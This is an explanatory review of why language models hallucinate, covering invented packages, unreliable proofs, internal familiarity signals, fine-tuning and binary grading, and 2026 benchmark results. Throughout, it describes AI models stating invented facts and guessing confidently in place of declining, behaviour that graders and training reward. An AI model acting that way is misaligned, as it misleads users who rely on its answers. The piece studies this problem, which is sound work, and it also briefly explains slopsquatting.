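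Kalai and colleagues suggest that the question "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may be rare in training data. That seems doubtful, because it is a well-known riddle and many websites give the answer. A model that has memorised the riddle could make the opposite mistake of calling unequal weights equal, for example by replying that a pound of feathers weighs the same as two pounds of lead.

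Letter counting shows that a strange question isn't always the main problem. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, which has one, and told it to give only the number. In ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about as badly, with some answers as high as 6 and 7.

Distribution shift may have contributed to DeepSeek-V3's miscount, since few texts count the letters in company names. But DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, counts letters reliably. It spelled out the name, checked each letter and found one D. Assuming that the two models had similar training data, Kalai and colleagues conclude that the miscount probably had more to do with V3 being a weaker model than with the question being unfamiliar.

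Part of that weakness comes from tokenization. V3 receives the word as four tokens, so its input doesn't directly show the individual letters. Spelling the word out supplies them and replaces one unusual question with eight easy ones. The comparison with R1 is imperfect because the instruction to give only the number left V3 no room to spell the word out. R1's extra training in reasoning may also have included similar puzzles.

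Some models can't represent the necessary rule. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the previous two. It should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". Because both prompts end in "out of", the model must give the same probabilities for the next word. If it writes "her" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first sentence and q in the second, which averages to one half. More training text would not change this. Unlike in the case of the employee who forgot her contract, the prompt contains the information the model needs, but the model can't use it.

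### Reasoning outside a known training set

Zhao and colleagues trained their own models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters to find out what models do with questions that are certainly new. One operation replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. Another moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each puzzle names two operations, and the model has to write the intermediate string and then the final answer. This is a small version of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out steps before its answer.

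When the test used the same pairs of operations as training, the models got 100% of the puzzles completely right. The table shows the results when the test used a pair left out of training.

| Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Steps correct | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace–replace, replace–move, move–replace | Move–move | 100% | 0.01% |
| Replace–move, move–replace, move–move | Replace–replace | 100% | 0.01% |
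| Replace–move | Move–replace | 0% | 100% |
| Move–replace | Replace–move | 0% | 100% |

In the first row, the model was trained on both operations but never on two moves in a row. Every training puzzle that began with a move continued with a replacement. Moving twice turns APPLE into PPLEA and then PLEAP. Zhao and colleagues explain that the models instead used the most similar pair they had learned. A model that does this writes PPLEA correctly and then CCYRN, which is the answer for a move followed by a replacement.

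Conversely, in the last two rows a model can apply the operations in the wrong order, write a wrong intermediate string and still get the right answer, because replacing and moving give CCYRN in either order.

Zhao and colleagues also tested operations that had never appeared in training, and the models got none of these puzzles right. This is weaker evidence about reasoning than it looks, because a model with no training on an operation can't know what its symbol means. Solving such a puzzle is like computing 3 ★ 4 without being told what ★ means.

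Models trained only on four-letter strings similarly failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they invented or dropped letters to make the output four letters long. Small changes to a puzzle's wording also lowered accuracy, and inserting a token lowered it the most.

When Zhao and colleagues added examples of the missing kind, about 15 in every 100,000, the models quickly learned to handle such cases. The researchers see this as support for their view that chain-of-thought reasoning reproduces patterns from training and is "a brittle mirage" beyond them. The result also suggests that the models had nearly learned the general rule and lacked only evidence that any operation can follow any other.

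One objection is that these models are small and were trained on very narrow data. The ones trained from scratch had between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters. With only three pairs of operations to learn, a model can succeed by memorising each pair, so it doesn't have to learn the operations separately. A large commercial model trains on text too varied for it to memorise every combination, and a general rule may be easier to learn.

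Zhao and colleagues found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on the puzzles. This only partly answers the objection about size, because these models are still far smaller than the leading ones and the fine-tuning data were just as narrow. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that artificial puzzles may not capture the richness of natural language. Their experiment shows that correct-looking steps can end in a false answer, but we can't infer from it how often this happens in a leading model.

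### Software packages that do not exist

In programming, a pattern often supplies only part of an answer. A package is a bundle of ready-made code that programmers install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Package names follow conventions, so a model can make up a name that suits the task. But the conventions don't determine whether anyone has published a package under that name.

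Programmers who use Ember, a framework for building websites, refer to parts of it by names such as @ember/service, and many npm packages have names of the same form. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, suggests that models extend this convention and tell users to install @ember/service. No such package exists, because Ember includes that part in its main package.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 samples of code with 16 models that newer ones have since replaced. The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for OpenAI's models and 21.7% for open models.

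Most of the invented names weren't misspellings of real ones. Of 76,489 invented Python package names, only 13.4% were within two characters of a real name, and almost half were six or more changes away. Only 0.17% were outdated names of packages that had since been deleted, while 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages.

The same names also tended to come back. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name appeared all ten times, and in 39% it never reappeared. The model gives a high probability to a name that appears every time, unlike "Toronto" in the example about Canada's capital, which was an accident of sampling. Settings that exclude unlikely tokens will therefore not remove such a name. When they tried these settings, the rate of invented packages rose slightly.

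Yet the models often had some of the knowledge they needed. Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular names were valid Python packages. Three correctly classified names from code they had generated more than 75% of the time, while the fourth, CodeLlama, accepted most names as valid.

Churilov ran the same prompts on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models mentioned didn't exist, which Churilov considers on par with the rate for commercial models in 2024. However, Spracklen and colleagues got most of their package names by asking each model to list the packages a task required, while Churilov extracted them from code and installation commands. Asking for a list may encourage a model to name something, so the figures may overstate or understate how much the newer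 models improved.

Both studies used the same set of prompts, and the wording of the request mattered. About half the prompts were questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow, and a language model had written the rest. Churilov's five models invented 2.3–3.1% of packages for the programmers' questions and 4.8–5.4% for the model-written prompts. Churilov cautiously suggests that the model-written prompts are further from the training distribution. But Spracklen and colleagues had created each of those prompts from the description of a specific package. Such a prompt may call for one particular package, while many Stack Overflow questions need none, which could also explain the difference.

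Within each half of the prompts, rates were higher for topics and packages popular in 2023 than for older ones. The knowledge cutoff partly explains this for the 2024 models, but it can hardly explain the same pattern in models from 2026. A more likely reason is that the newer packages appear in fewer documents, as other rare facts do.

Invented packages are hard to count accurately, partly because Python code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. Churilov's earlier versions counted some correct code as hallucinated for this reason. Fixing this and other mistakes lowered every model's hallucination rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that treating Python's built-in modules as missing packages would raise the average rate for eight models from 24.7% to 32.3%.

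Models also extend patterns inside packages. If a library has functions called load_csv and load_json, a model may also use load_yaml, which the developers never wrote. In the Go language, a package's name is usually a web address. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) found that models typically got the website right but the rest of the address wrong, and that more than half of the github.com addresses they generated did not exist. A model can easily learn the website's name because thousands of packages share it, but each package has its own path.

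### Proofs that no training text contained

AI models have found proofs of major theorems, which they could not have done if they could only repeat combinations from their training data. That limit had seemed plausible less than five years earlier. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, quote a 2022 article's observation that machine learning seemed unable to learn simple arithmetic, such as multiplying large numbers.

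One of these results refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some combination of true and false values for a set of variables satisfies every condition in a list. A typical condition is "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". With 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. The hypothesis, proposed in 1999, was that for some constant c above zero, every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables.

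Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, describe the algorithm that OpenAI published in October 2026. Apart from a factor that grows much more slowly, it takes

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. As n grows, log log n / √(log n) falls towards zero, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards.

The models can't have copied this result from a text that treated it as known. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) says that hundreds if not thousands of published results relied on the hypothesis, so much of the relevant training text would have assumed the opposite of what the models proved.

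There are other such successes. Quanta Magazine reported that 10,000 AI agents run by OpenAI found in September 2026 that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can "blow up". OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* includes a disproof of a long-standing conjecture about groups and new limits on how densely spheres can be packed.

These results may still rest on familiar methods. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* explains that the mathematical tools were known but hadn't been used on this problem before. The proof therefore combined familiar parts in a new way. Zhao's small models scored 0.01% on that kind of task, but the proof shows that their failure can't be a general limit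 on language models.

But these successes don't show that a model's first answer to a new problem is reliable. OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October 2026, but *Open No More* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026) reports that the AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. A system that fails to solve a problem hallucinates if it presents a faulty proof as valid instead of reporting that it has no proof, which checking is meant to prevent.

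### What checking adds

Suppose a model produces a valid proof in 2% of its attempts and a faulty one in the other 98%. A user who takes the first attempt will usually receive a faulty proof. If the model instead makes 64 independent attempts and a program rejects every faulty proof, the user has about a 73% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁴) of receiving a valid proof and otherwise receives none. The model hallucinates as often as before, but the program stops its errors from reaching the user.

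Real attempts are less independent than this. If a model invents the same package in ten out of ten attempts, another attempt is unlikely to help. Agreement between models doesn't replace checking either, because all five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names. Agents that check each other's work can still help. For one successful proof, OpenAI told its model to divide the work among as many as 64 agents, and Scientific American describes communication between agents as a known way to reduce false proofs and invented references.

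This approach suits questions whose answers follow from rules, because a checker can test each step without knowing the answer in advance. It is much less useful for recalling someone's birthday, because only a record of the date can confirm a guess, and anyone who has the record doesn't need the model to guess.

An answer can also follow from rules and still be infeasible to compute. Kalai and colleagues mention requests to decrypt a message when no feasible computation can do so. A model that writes a plausible message has invented it, and thinking for longer will not help, so it should decline. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. In a 3-SAT puzzle, anyone can test a proposed combination of true and false values by checking each condition in turn. But if the model replies that no combination works, there may be no quick way to check that.

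Running the new 3-SAT algorithm would not have shown whether OpenAI's claim was true. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every combination unless its input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The evidence for the speed-up is the proof, which OpenAI had also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

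Lean guarantees that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that this statement matches the ordinary-language claim. Szeider did this for the refutation and found that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis. Checking the statement is far less work than reading the proof. For a set of OpenAI's earlier results, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader has twelve statements to check instead of 249 pages.

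Software registries are a weaker check because they confirm only that a package exists. An attacker can register a name that models often invent and publish harmful code under it, a tactic called slopsquatting. A user who looks up the name will then find a real package. Of the 2,282 invented names that Churilov tracked, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware.

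## Why the model answers instead of declining or asking

A missing fact does harm only if the model answers anyway. Models with the same gap differ widely in how often they answer, as Pęzik and colleagues found with events after the knowledge cutoff, so something other than the gap must explain the difference.

Models answer instead of declining or asking partly because the internal signal that indicates whether a subject is familiar sometimes fails. Training also contributes, because fine-tuning can teach a model to state facts it doesn't know, and developers often score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know".

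### A signal for familiar names

Before a language model writes any answer, it seems to have an internal signal of whether it can recall facts about the person or film in question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google. The researchers took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata and asked the models for details about each one. They classed a subject as known if the model got at least two details right and as unknown if it got every detail wrong, and they discarded the rest.

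As a model processes text, it represents each token as a long list of numbers and updates the list at every layer. The raw list is hard to interpret, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites it as a sum of a few simpler patterns called features:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the list for one token, each d is the direction for one feature, each a is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for inaccurate reconstructions and for every feature it uses, so most values of a are zero for any given token.

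For each feature, Ferrando and colleagues computed the share of known subjects on which it was active, minus the share of unknown ones. Some features were active almost only on one group. The same features separated known from unknown players, films, cities and songs, and the ones that did so best were in the middle layers. In the smaller model, the leading "unknown" feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", and its "known" counterpart was active on the real names. The unknown features were also more active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

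These patterns alone don't prove that the model uses the signal. To test this, the researchers added a multiple of a feature's direction to the model's own numbers:

x_new = x + α × d

Adding the "unknown" direction made the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 model decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown subjects, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. In one example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer. Across the 100 questions, adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly. Altering the model's weights so that it could no longer write in the "unknown" direction reduced them much more.

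The features came from the base model, which had not yet been trained as an assistant, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training probably reused a mechanism the model already had. This fits Google's training of Gemma 2, which included examples that encouraged the model to refuse when it lacked an answer.

The signal also affects whether the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text, carry facts about a subject to the place where the answer begins. These heads paid less attention to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to famous names. A false "unknown" signal could therefore both cause a refusal and interfere with recalling the fact.

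These interventions are limited evidence. The added direction was about twice as large as the model's whole representation of the token, far larger than a normal fluctuation. The effects were similar but weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B, and all of these models are very small by current standards. The labels are also imperfect, because a model can correctly guess two details about a subject it doesn't know, or fail to recall details about one it does.

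The signal also had little effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a given player or film. The model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and changing the features moved its answers only a little. A model's answers therefore may not indicate that a name is unfamiliar, even when some part of the model has registered that it is.

### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

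*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time. The model answered "basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but answered that it couldn't tell when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name.

The researchers found "can't answer" features that were on by default, because other features that are active whenever a user addresses the assistant helped activate them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model named his sport. When it was about Michael Batkin, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features, so they stayed active.

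When the researchers then artificially activated the "known answer" features while asking about Batkin, the model replied that he plays chess. Suppressing the "can't answer" features directly had a similar effect. The question and the model's stored facts stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the features control whether the model answers in these prompts.

The mechanism fails when the model has learned the name but not the requested fact. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write. The researchers think his name was familiar enough to switch off the default refusal. With the refusal off, the model gave a plausible title from the right field.

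Familiarity is a reasonable shortcut, since a model that recognises a name has usually learned something about the person. But a correct answer depends on a particular fact, which the model may not have learned. A famous person can appear on thousands of web pages that never give their date of birth. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest another way to fail, because the strongest models they tested had stored almost all the tested facts but couldn't recall many of them. For those facts, the answer could be wrong even though a "known" signal would be accurate.

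The same shortcut may contribute to some of the inventions described earlier. "Levamisole dermatitis" includes the name of a real drug, and @ember/service the name of a real framework. If the familiar part is enough to suppress a refusal, the model will explain a disease or install a package that doesn't exist. This is a guess, because nobody has traced the mechanism in those cases.

The two studies describe the default differently. Claude 3.5 Haiku declines unless it recognises the subject. Gemma 2 declined far less often once the researchers had removed its "unknown" direction, which suggests that its refusals depended on detecting unfamiliarity. The difference may come from how the companies trained their models or from the methods used to study them. Anthropic's team traced only a small number of prompts and reported that their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter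 of the prompts they tried. Neither study shows which mechanism the leading models of late 2026 use.

### Signals for prompts that lack the answer

A familiarity signal doesn't help the employee who forgot to attach her contract, because contracts are familiar to the model. Catching the omission would require a signal that the prompt is incomplete.

*The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability* (Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) gave models passages and questions, including some questions the passages couldn't answer. Even when a model invented an answer, a simple classifier could often detect from the model's internal activations that the question was unanswerable. The activations for the first token of the answer were especially informative. The models' activations therefore contained some information about the gap that their replies didn't reflect.

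A classifier can pick up a pattern that the model itself never uses. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) went further by changing the models' behaviour. Adding or removing a direction associated with unanswerable questions controlled whether two open models abstained, as the familiarity directions had done in Gemma 2. The direction also generalised to questions with no agreed answer, such as matters of taste or unsettled science.

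Ferrando and colleagues also looked for signs that a chat model was uncertain about a particular answer. They removed the questions it had declined and compared its activity just before correct and incorrect answers. Given one correct and one incorrect answer picked at random, the activity of one feature would tell which was which 73.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The same feature was active on ordinary text about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation.

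A score of 73 is useful but far from reliable. A system that declined every question on which the feature was active would still give many wrong answers and withhold many good ones. The signal also cannot explain why these models answered, because the researchers selected cases in which they did. It does show that, for some invented answers, the model's internal state contained information that the answer might be wrong, which training could use.

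### Fine-tuning on facts the model did not know

Human experts or other models write many of the answers in fine-tuning data, and these answers may contain facts that the model being trained has never learned. Fine-tuning then rewards the model for making claims that nothing it has learned supports.

*Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes a model invent more. The researchers used PaLM 2-M, a Google model that is now several generations old, and simple factual questions based on Wikidata. They first estimated what the model knew. They put each question to it with ten different sets of worked examples, once taking the most likely answer and then sampling several more. This gave four groups:

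- **Highly known** facts, where the most likely answer was always right.
- **Maybe known** facts, where it was right for some sets of examples.
- **Weakly known** facts, where it was never right but a sampled answer sometimes was.
- **Unknown** facts, where every answer was wrong.

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on equally sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Early in training, when it had fitted mostly known examples, the unknown ones had little effect on its accuracy on other questions. As it learned the unknown facts, that accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how many it had learned.

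The results were clearest when the training set contained only one group. This table shows accuracy on a test set containing all four groups, at its peak during training and after the model had fitted nearly all the training examples.

| Facts used for fine-tuning | Accuracy at the best moment | Accuracy after full training |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% |
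| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The fine-tuning also damaged the model's ability to answer questions about facts it had known well. With only unknown facts in the training set, accuracy on the highly known test facts fell from about 96% to 56% between the two moments.

The model may have learned a general habit of stating things it doesn't have in its weights, or the new facts may have interfered with the old ones, as happens in many kinds of continued training. The test can't fully separate these explanations, because it counted every wrong answer as a hallucination and the ordinary training sets contained no refusals. However, replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline in accuracy on the questions the model chose to answer, which suggests that the content of those examples matters.

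*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about models' tendency to answer. The researchers changed only the training responses to questions that the model didn't know. As the test questions became more unfamiliar, the model's replies moved towards those responses, whether they were specific answers or "I don't know".

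This follows from the way training works. Suppose a model can't tell a group of unfamiliar multiple-choice questions apart, and in the training data 60% of them have the answer B and 40% have C. The model has to give the same probabilities q to all of them. Its average loss is

−0.6 × log q(B) − 0.4 × log q(C)

which is lowest when q(B) is 0.6 and q(C) is 0.4. The best it can do is to copy the mix of responses in the group. If every response in the group is "I don't know", the lowest loss comes from giving that reply a probability of 1. The same reasoning explains why a model asked for an unknown birthday produces a well-formed date. Dates are what training has paired with such questions.

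A milder version of the problem can occur with facts that aren't entirely new to the model. *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan, 2024) found that fine-tuning on little-known facts gave worse factual accuracy than fine-tuning on popular ones, even when the model had seen all of the facts in pretraining. The researchers suggest that poorly stored facts teach a model to ignore the subject's name and give a generic answer.

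This account may also explain why Mistral abstained less after Joren and colleagues fine-tuned it, even when the training included "I don't know" examples. They chose the questions for those examples at random or because the documents were insufficient, without checking which ones the model could already answer. The fine-tuning may therefore have trained it to decline some questions it could answer and to answer others it couldn't.

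These experiments predate current models, and companies rarely publish their fine-tuning data. Kalai and colleagues summarise Gekhman's result as an early fall in hallucinations followed by a rise, so a developer who stops training before the rise may see little harm. Unfamiliar facts remain a plausible cause of guessing in today's models, but nobody outside the companies can say how much of it they explain.

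### How right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Even a model with an accurate sense of its own ignorance would have a reason to guess if its score depended only on correct answers. Kalai and colleagues call a grader binary if it gives 1 point for a correct response and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a guess has a probability q of being right, its expected score is

q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q

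When a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong answer or an abstention scores 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining, and it scores better on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right. A model that guesses 1,000 unknown birthdays at random can expect to score about three points and state roughly 997 false dates, but it would score 0 if it declined them all.

Kalai and colleagues compare two imaginary models that can reliably answer the same questions. Model A indicates when it is uncertain, and Model B always guesses. Suppose both can reliably answer 60 questions out of 100, and a quarter of B's guesses on the other 40 are right. Model A scores 60 with no false answers, and Model B scores 70 with 30 false answers, so a table that ranks models by accuracy puts B first.

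Kalai and colleagues then checked how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine gave it no credit, including GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which use multiple-choice questions, and SWE-bench, which checks whether a software patch passes its tests. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10, but its grading instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten benchmarks used language models as graders. The researchers point out that such graders may sometimes accept a wrong answer that sounds convincing, which slightly increases the incentive to bluff.

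A binary grader also gives 0 to a reply that asks the user a question, such as "What notice period does your contract give?", because it contains no answer. Many tests don't allow questions at all. In AA-Briefcase, a test of office work run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the agent is told that it can't interact with the user and should record any assumptions in its final summary. It may give up if it concludes that a task is impossible, for instance because a necessary file is missing, but it can't request the file. This design is sensible for a test that has to run thousands of times without people, but it doesn't show developers whether a model asks when it should.

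The arithmetic proves that guessing maximises a model's score under binary grading, but what this explains is less certain, because a benchmark doesn't change a model's weights. It can affect the model only through the developer, who may choose the training method or saved version with the highest score. Joren and colleagues did this on a small scale when they kept the version of Mistral with the most correct answers. Developers also run private tests for honesty, such as OpenAI's measurements of answers about missing images, and these can lead them to favour versions that guess less.

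Grading cannot be the original cause of hallucination either, because base models invent facts before anyone has graded them. Kalai and colleagues' own theory describes the statistical reasons for this. Grading helps explain why later training often hasn't taught models to stop, though it could have. Kalai and colleagues propose changing the scoring by stating a penalty for wrong answers in each test's instructions.

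### What reinforcement learning did to abstention

Some kinds of training use binary scores directly to adjust the model. To improve a model's reasoning, developers give it problems with known answers, let it attempt each one several times, and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. A common version makes an attempt more likely if it scores above the average for the same problem.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. One gives the right answer by luck, five give wrong answers, and in two the model says that it can't solve the problem. With a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, the average reward is 1/8. Training makes the lucky attempt more likely because it scored above the average, and makes the two honest attempts less likely, just like the five wrong ones, because they scored below it. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the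 average and training changes nothing. This reward can therefore make the model less likely to admit that it can't solve a problem, but never more likely.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) measured the effect on maths problems that the researchers had made unanswerable by removing or changing information, like the snowball question without the rate. Standard reinforcement learning on ordinary problems cut models' refusal rate by more than 80%. When unanswerable problems made up 10% of the training data, with a reward for recognising them, most of the appropriate refusals returned and accuracy on solvable problems fell only slightly. The improvement carried over to factual questions.

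This is good evidence about the cause because the experiment changed only the mix of problems and kept the training method the same. Reinforcement learning stops models from abstaining when every training problem has an answer and only answers can earn a reward, but it doesn't have to. The experiment used small open models, so the size of the effect may be different in larger systems.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered a wider range of gaps, using 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline, including underspecified questions, false premises, outdated information and problems with no known solution. The researchers tested 20 models, including some of the leading systems at the time. Larger models answered more questions correctly than smaller ones but were hardly better at abstaining.

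To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared reasoning models with counterparts without it. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even in maths and science, which such training focuses on. Letting a model reason for longer tended to improve its accuracy but reduce its abstentions. A carefully written instruction helped, but the researchers concluded that it didn't make the models able to reason about their own uncertainty.

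Their results are compatible with Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning helps a model recall facts it has stored, though the two seem to conflict. A model that reasons for longer will find more of the answers it has stored, but it will also find more material for making up an answer it doesn't have. The first effect matters more on a quiz about well-documented facts, while on a problem that lacks a necessary number, each extra step gives the model another chance to assume one.

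The damage is avoidable. GPT-5, a later reasoning model than o3, gave confident answers about missing charts far less often. But GPT-5.2 guessed frequently under strict output rules, so such rules can be enough to bring guessing back.

### How often models guessed in late 2026

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark built to measure guessing on factual questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Version 1.1, in use since October 2026, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis (2026), the update removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones, and revised those that were ambiguous or wrong.

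Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a "hallucination rate" on v1.1 of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum reasoning effort and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort.

These figures don't mean that half of what the models say is false. As the page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines it, the rate is

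incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The denominator contains only the questions that the model failed to answer fully and correctly. The rate is the share of those questions that it answered wrongly instead of partially or not at all.

Accounts of the Gemini 4 models differ because Gemini 4 Carbon is listed at two effort levels. It scored 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, and Artificial Analysis lists the medium setting first. Both figures are correct on v1.1. Gemini 4 Argon scored 4% at high effort.

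The scores also depend on the version of the test. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put Argon at 15% and GPT-6 Astra at 51%. On the updated version, Argon's score fell to 4%, while GPT-6 Astra's changed by only one point. Repairs to faulty questions may explain part of this difference. If an answer key is wrong, a model that gives the true answer is counted as hallucinating, and such cases would make up a larger share of the errors of a model that rarely guesses.

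The firm also publishes a net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. With this score, the accuracy figures and the rates, we can work out roughly what happened to every 100 questions. The numbers below may not add up to 100 because of rounding.

| Model and effort | Correct | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |
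| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, and Fable 5.2 answered more questions correctly, so its denominator was smaller. Suppose a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 wrongly and declines 40, for a rate of 20%. If it then learns the answers to 20 of the questions it had declined, it still gives 10 wrong answers, but its rate rises to 33%. The rate measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining when it lacks the correct answer. The count of wrong answers is more useful to a user who wants to know how often a reply will be false.

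But the denominator doesn't explain the difference between Carbon's two settings. At high effort, it gave about five wrong answers per 100 questions. At medium effort, a rate of 4% means at most about four, even if the model had got nothing right, and the true number was probably closer to two. More reasoning seems to have led it to attempt more questions it couldn't answer, as it did for the models in AbstentionBench. But this is one model on one test, and the firm asks a model each question only once.

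A model can also have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had the next-lowest rate after the two Gemini results, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. This is why Artificial Analysis counts accuracy separately in its main index of model ability, giving a weight of 10% to accuracy on this test and 5% to avoiding hallucination. With Opus 5.5's results, an extra guess would raise the index only if its chance of being right were above roughly 83%. This part of a prominent ranking therefore reverses the incentive that Kalai and colleagues criticised, although several other tests in the index still give no credit for declining.

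Overall scores on this test have risen a lot. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best net scores in November 2025 were slightly above zero, so even the leading models were wrong almost as often as right. A year later, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions. Most of that progress could come from models knowing more, because a model with a rate near 57% still guesses more often than not when it doesn't know the answer.

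Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Opus 5.5 gave about 17 more correct answers per 100 than Argon, but also about 15 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about 1.1 times as much harm as a right one does good. Argon is better than Fable 5.2 once a wrong answer does about three times as much harm as a right one does good. That could easily be true for someone checking a drug dose, but it probably isn't for someone trying to remember the name of a film.

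## How these errors differ from errors inherited from bad training data

AA-Omniscience marks a false answer as wrong whether the model made it up or learned it from an inaccurate web page. A developer who wants to prevent the error has to know which happened, because removing inaccurate pages from the training data won't fix an answer the model made up.

One way to tell the causes apart is to ask what would have prevented the error. Attaching the employee's contract to the prompt would have prevented the error about her notice period, and enough training texts that gave Adam Kalai's birthday would have prevented the error about the date. A model that names Edison as the inventor of the light bulb has already learned from plenty of texts on the subject, so the remedy is cleaner data.

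| | Missing from the prompt | Missing from training | Present in training but false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false content | Typical values from other people's cases | The usual form of such answers | Texts that state the falsehood |
| Answers on repeated sampling | Vary, unless one value is far more common | Vary, unless a pattern strongly favours one answer | Mostly repeat, unless the texts disagree |
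| Effect of error-free training data | None | Little | Prevents the error |
| Effect of adding the right information to the prompt | Usually prevents the error | Usually prevents the error | Often prevents it, but the model may stick to what it learned |
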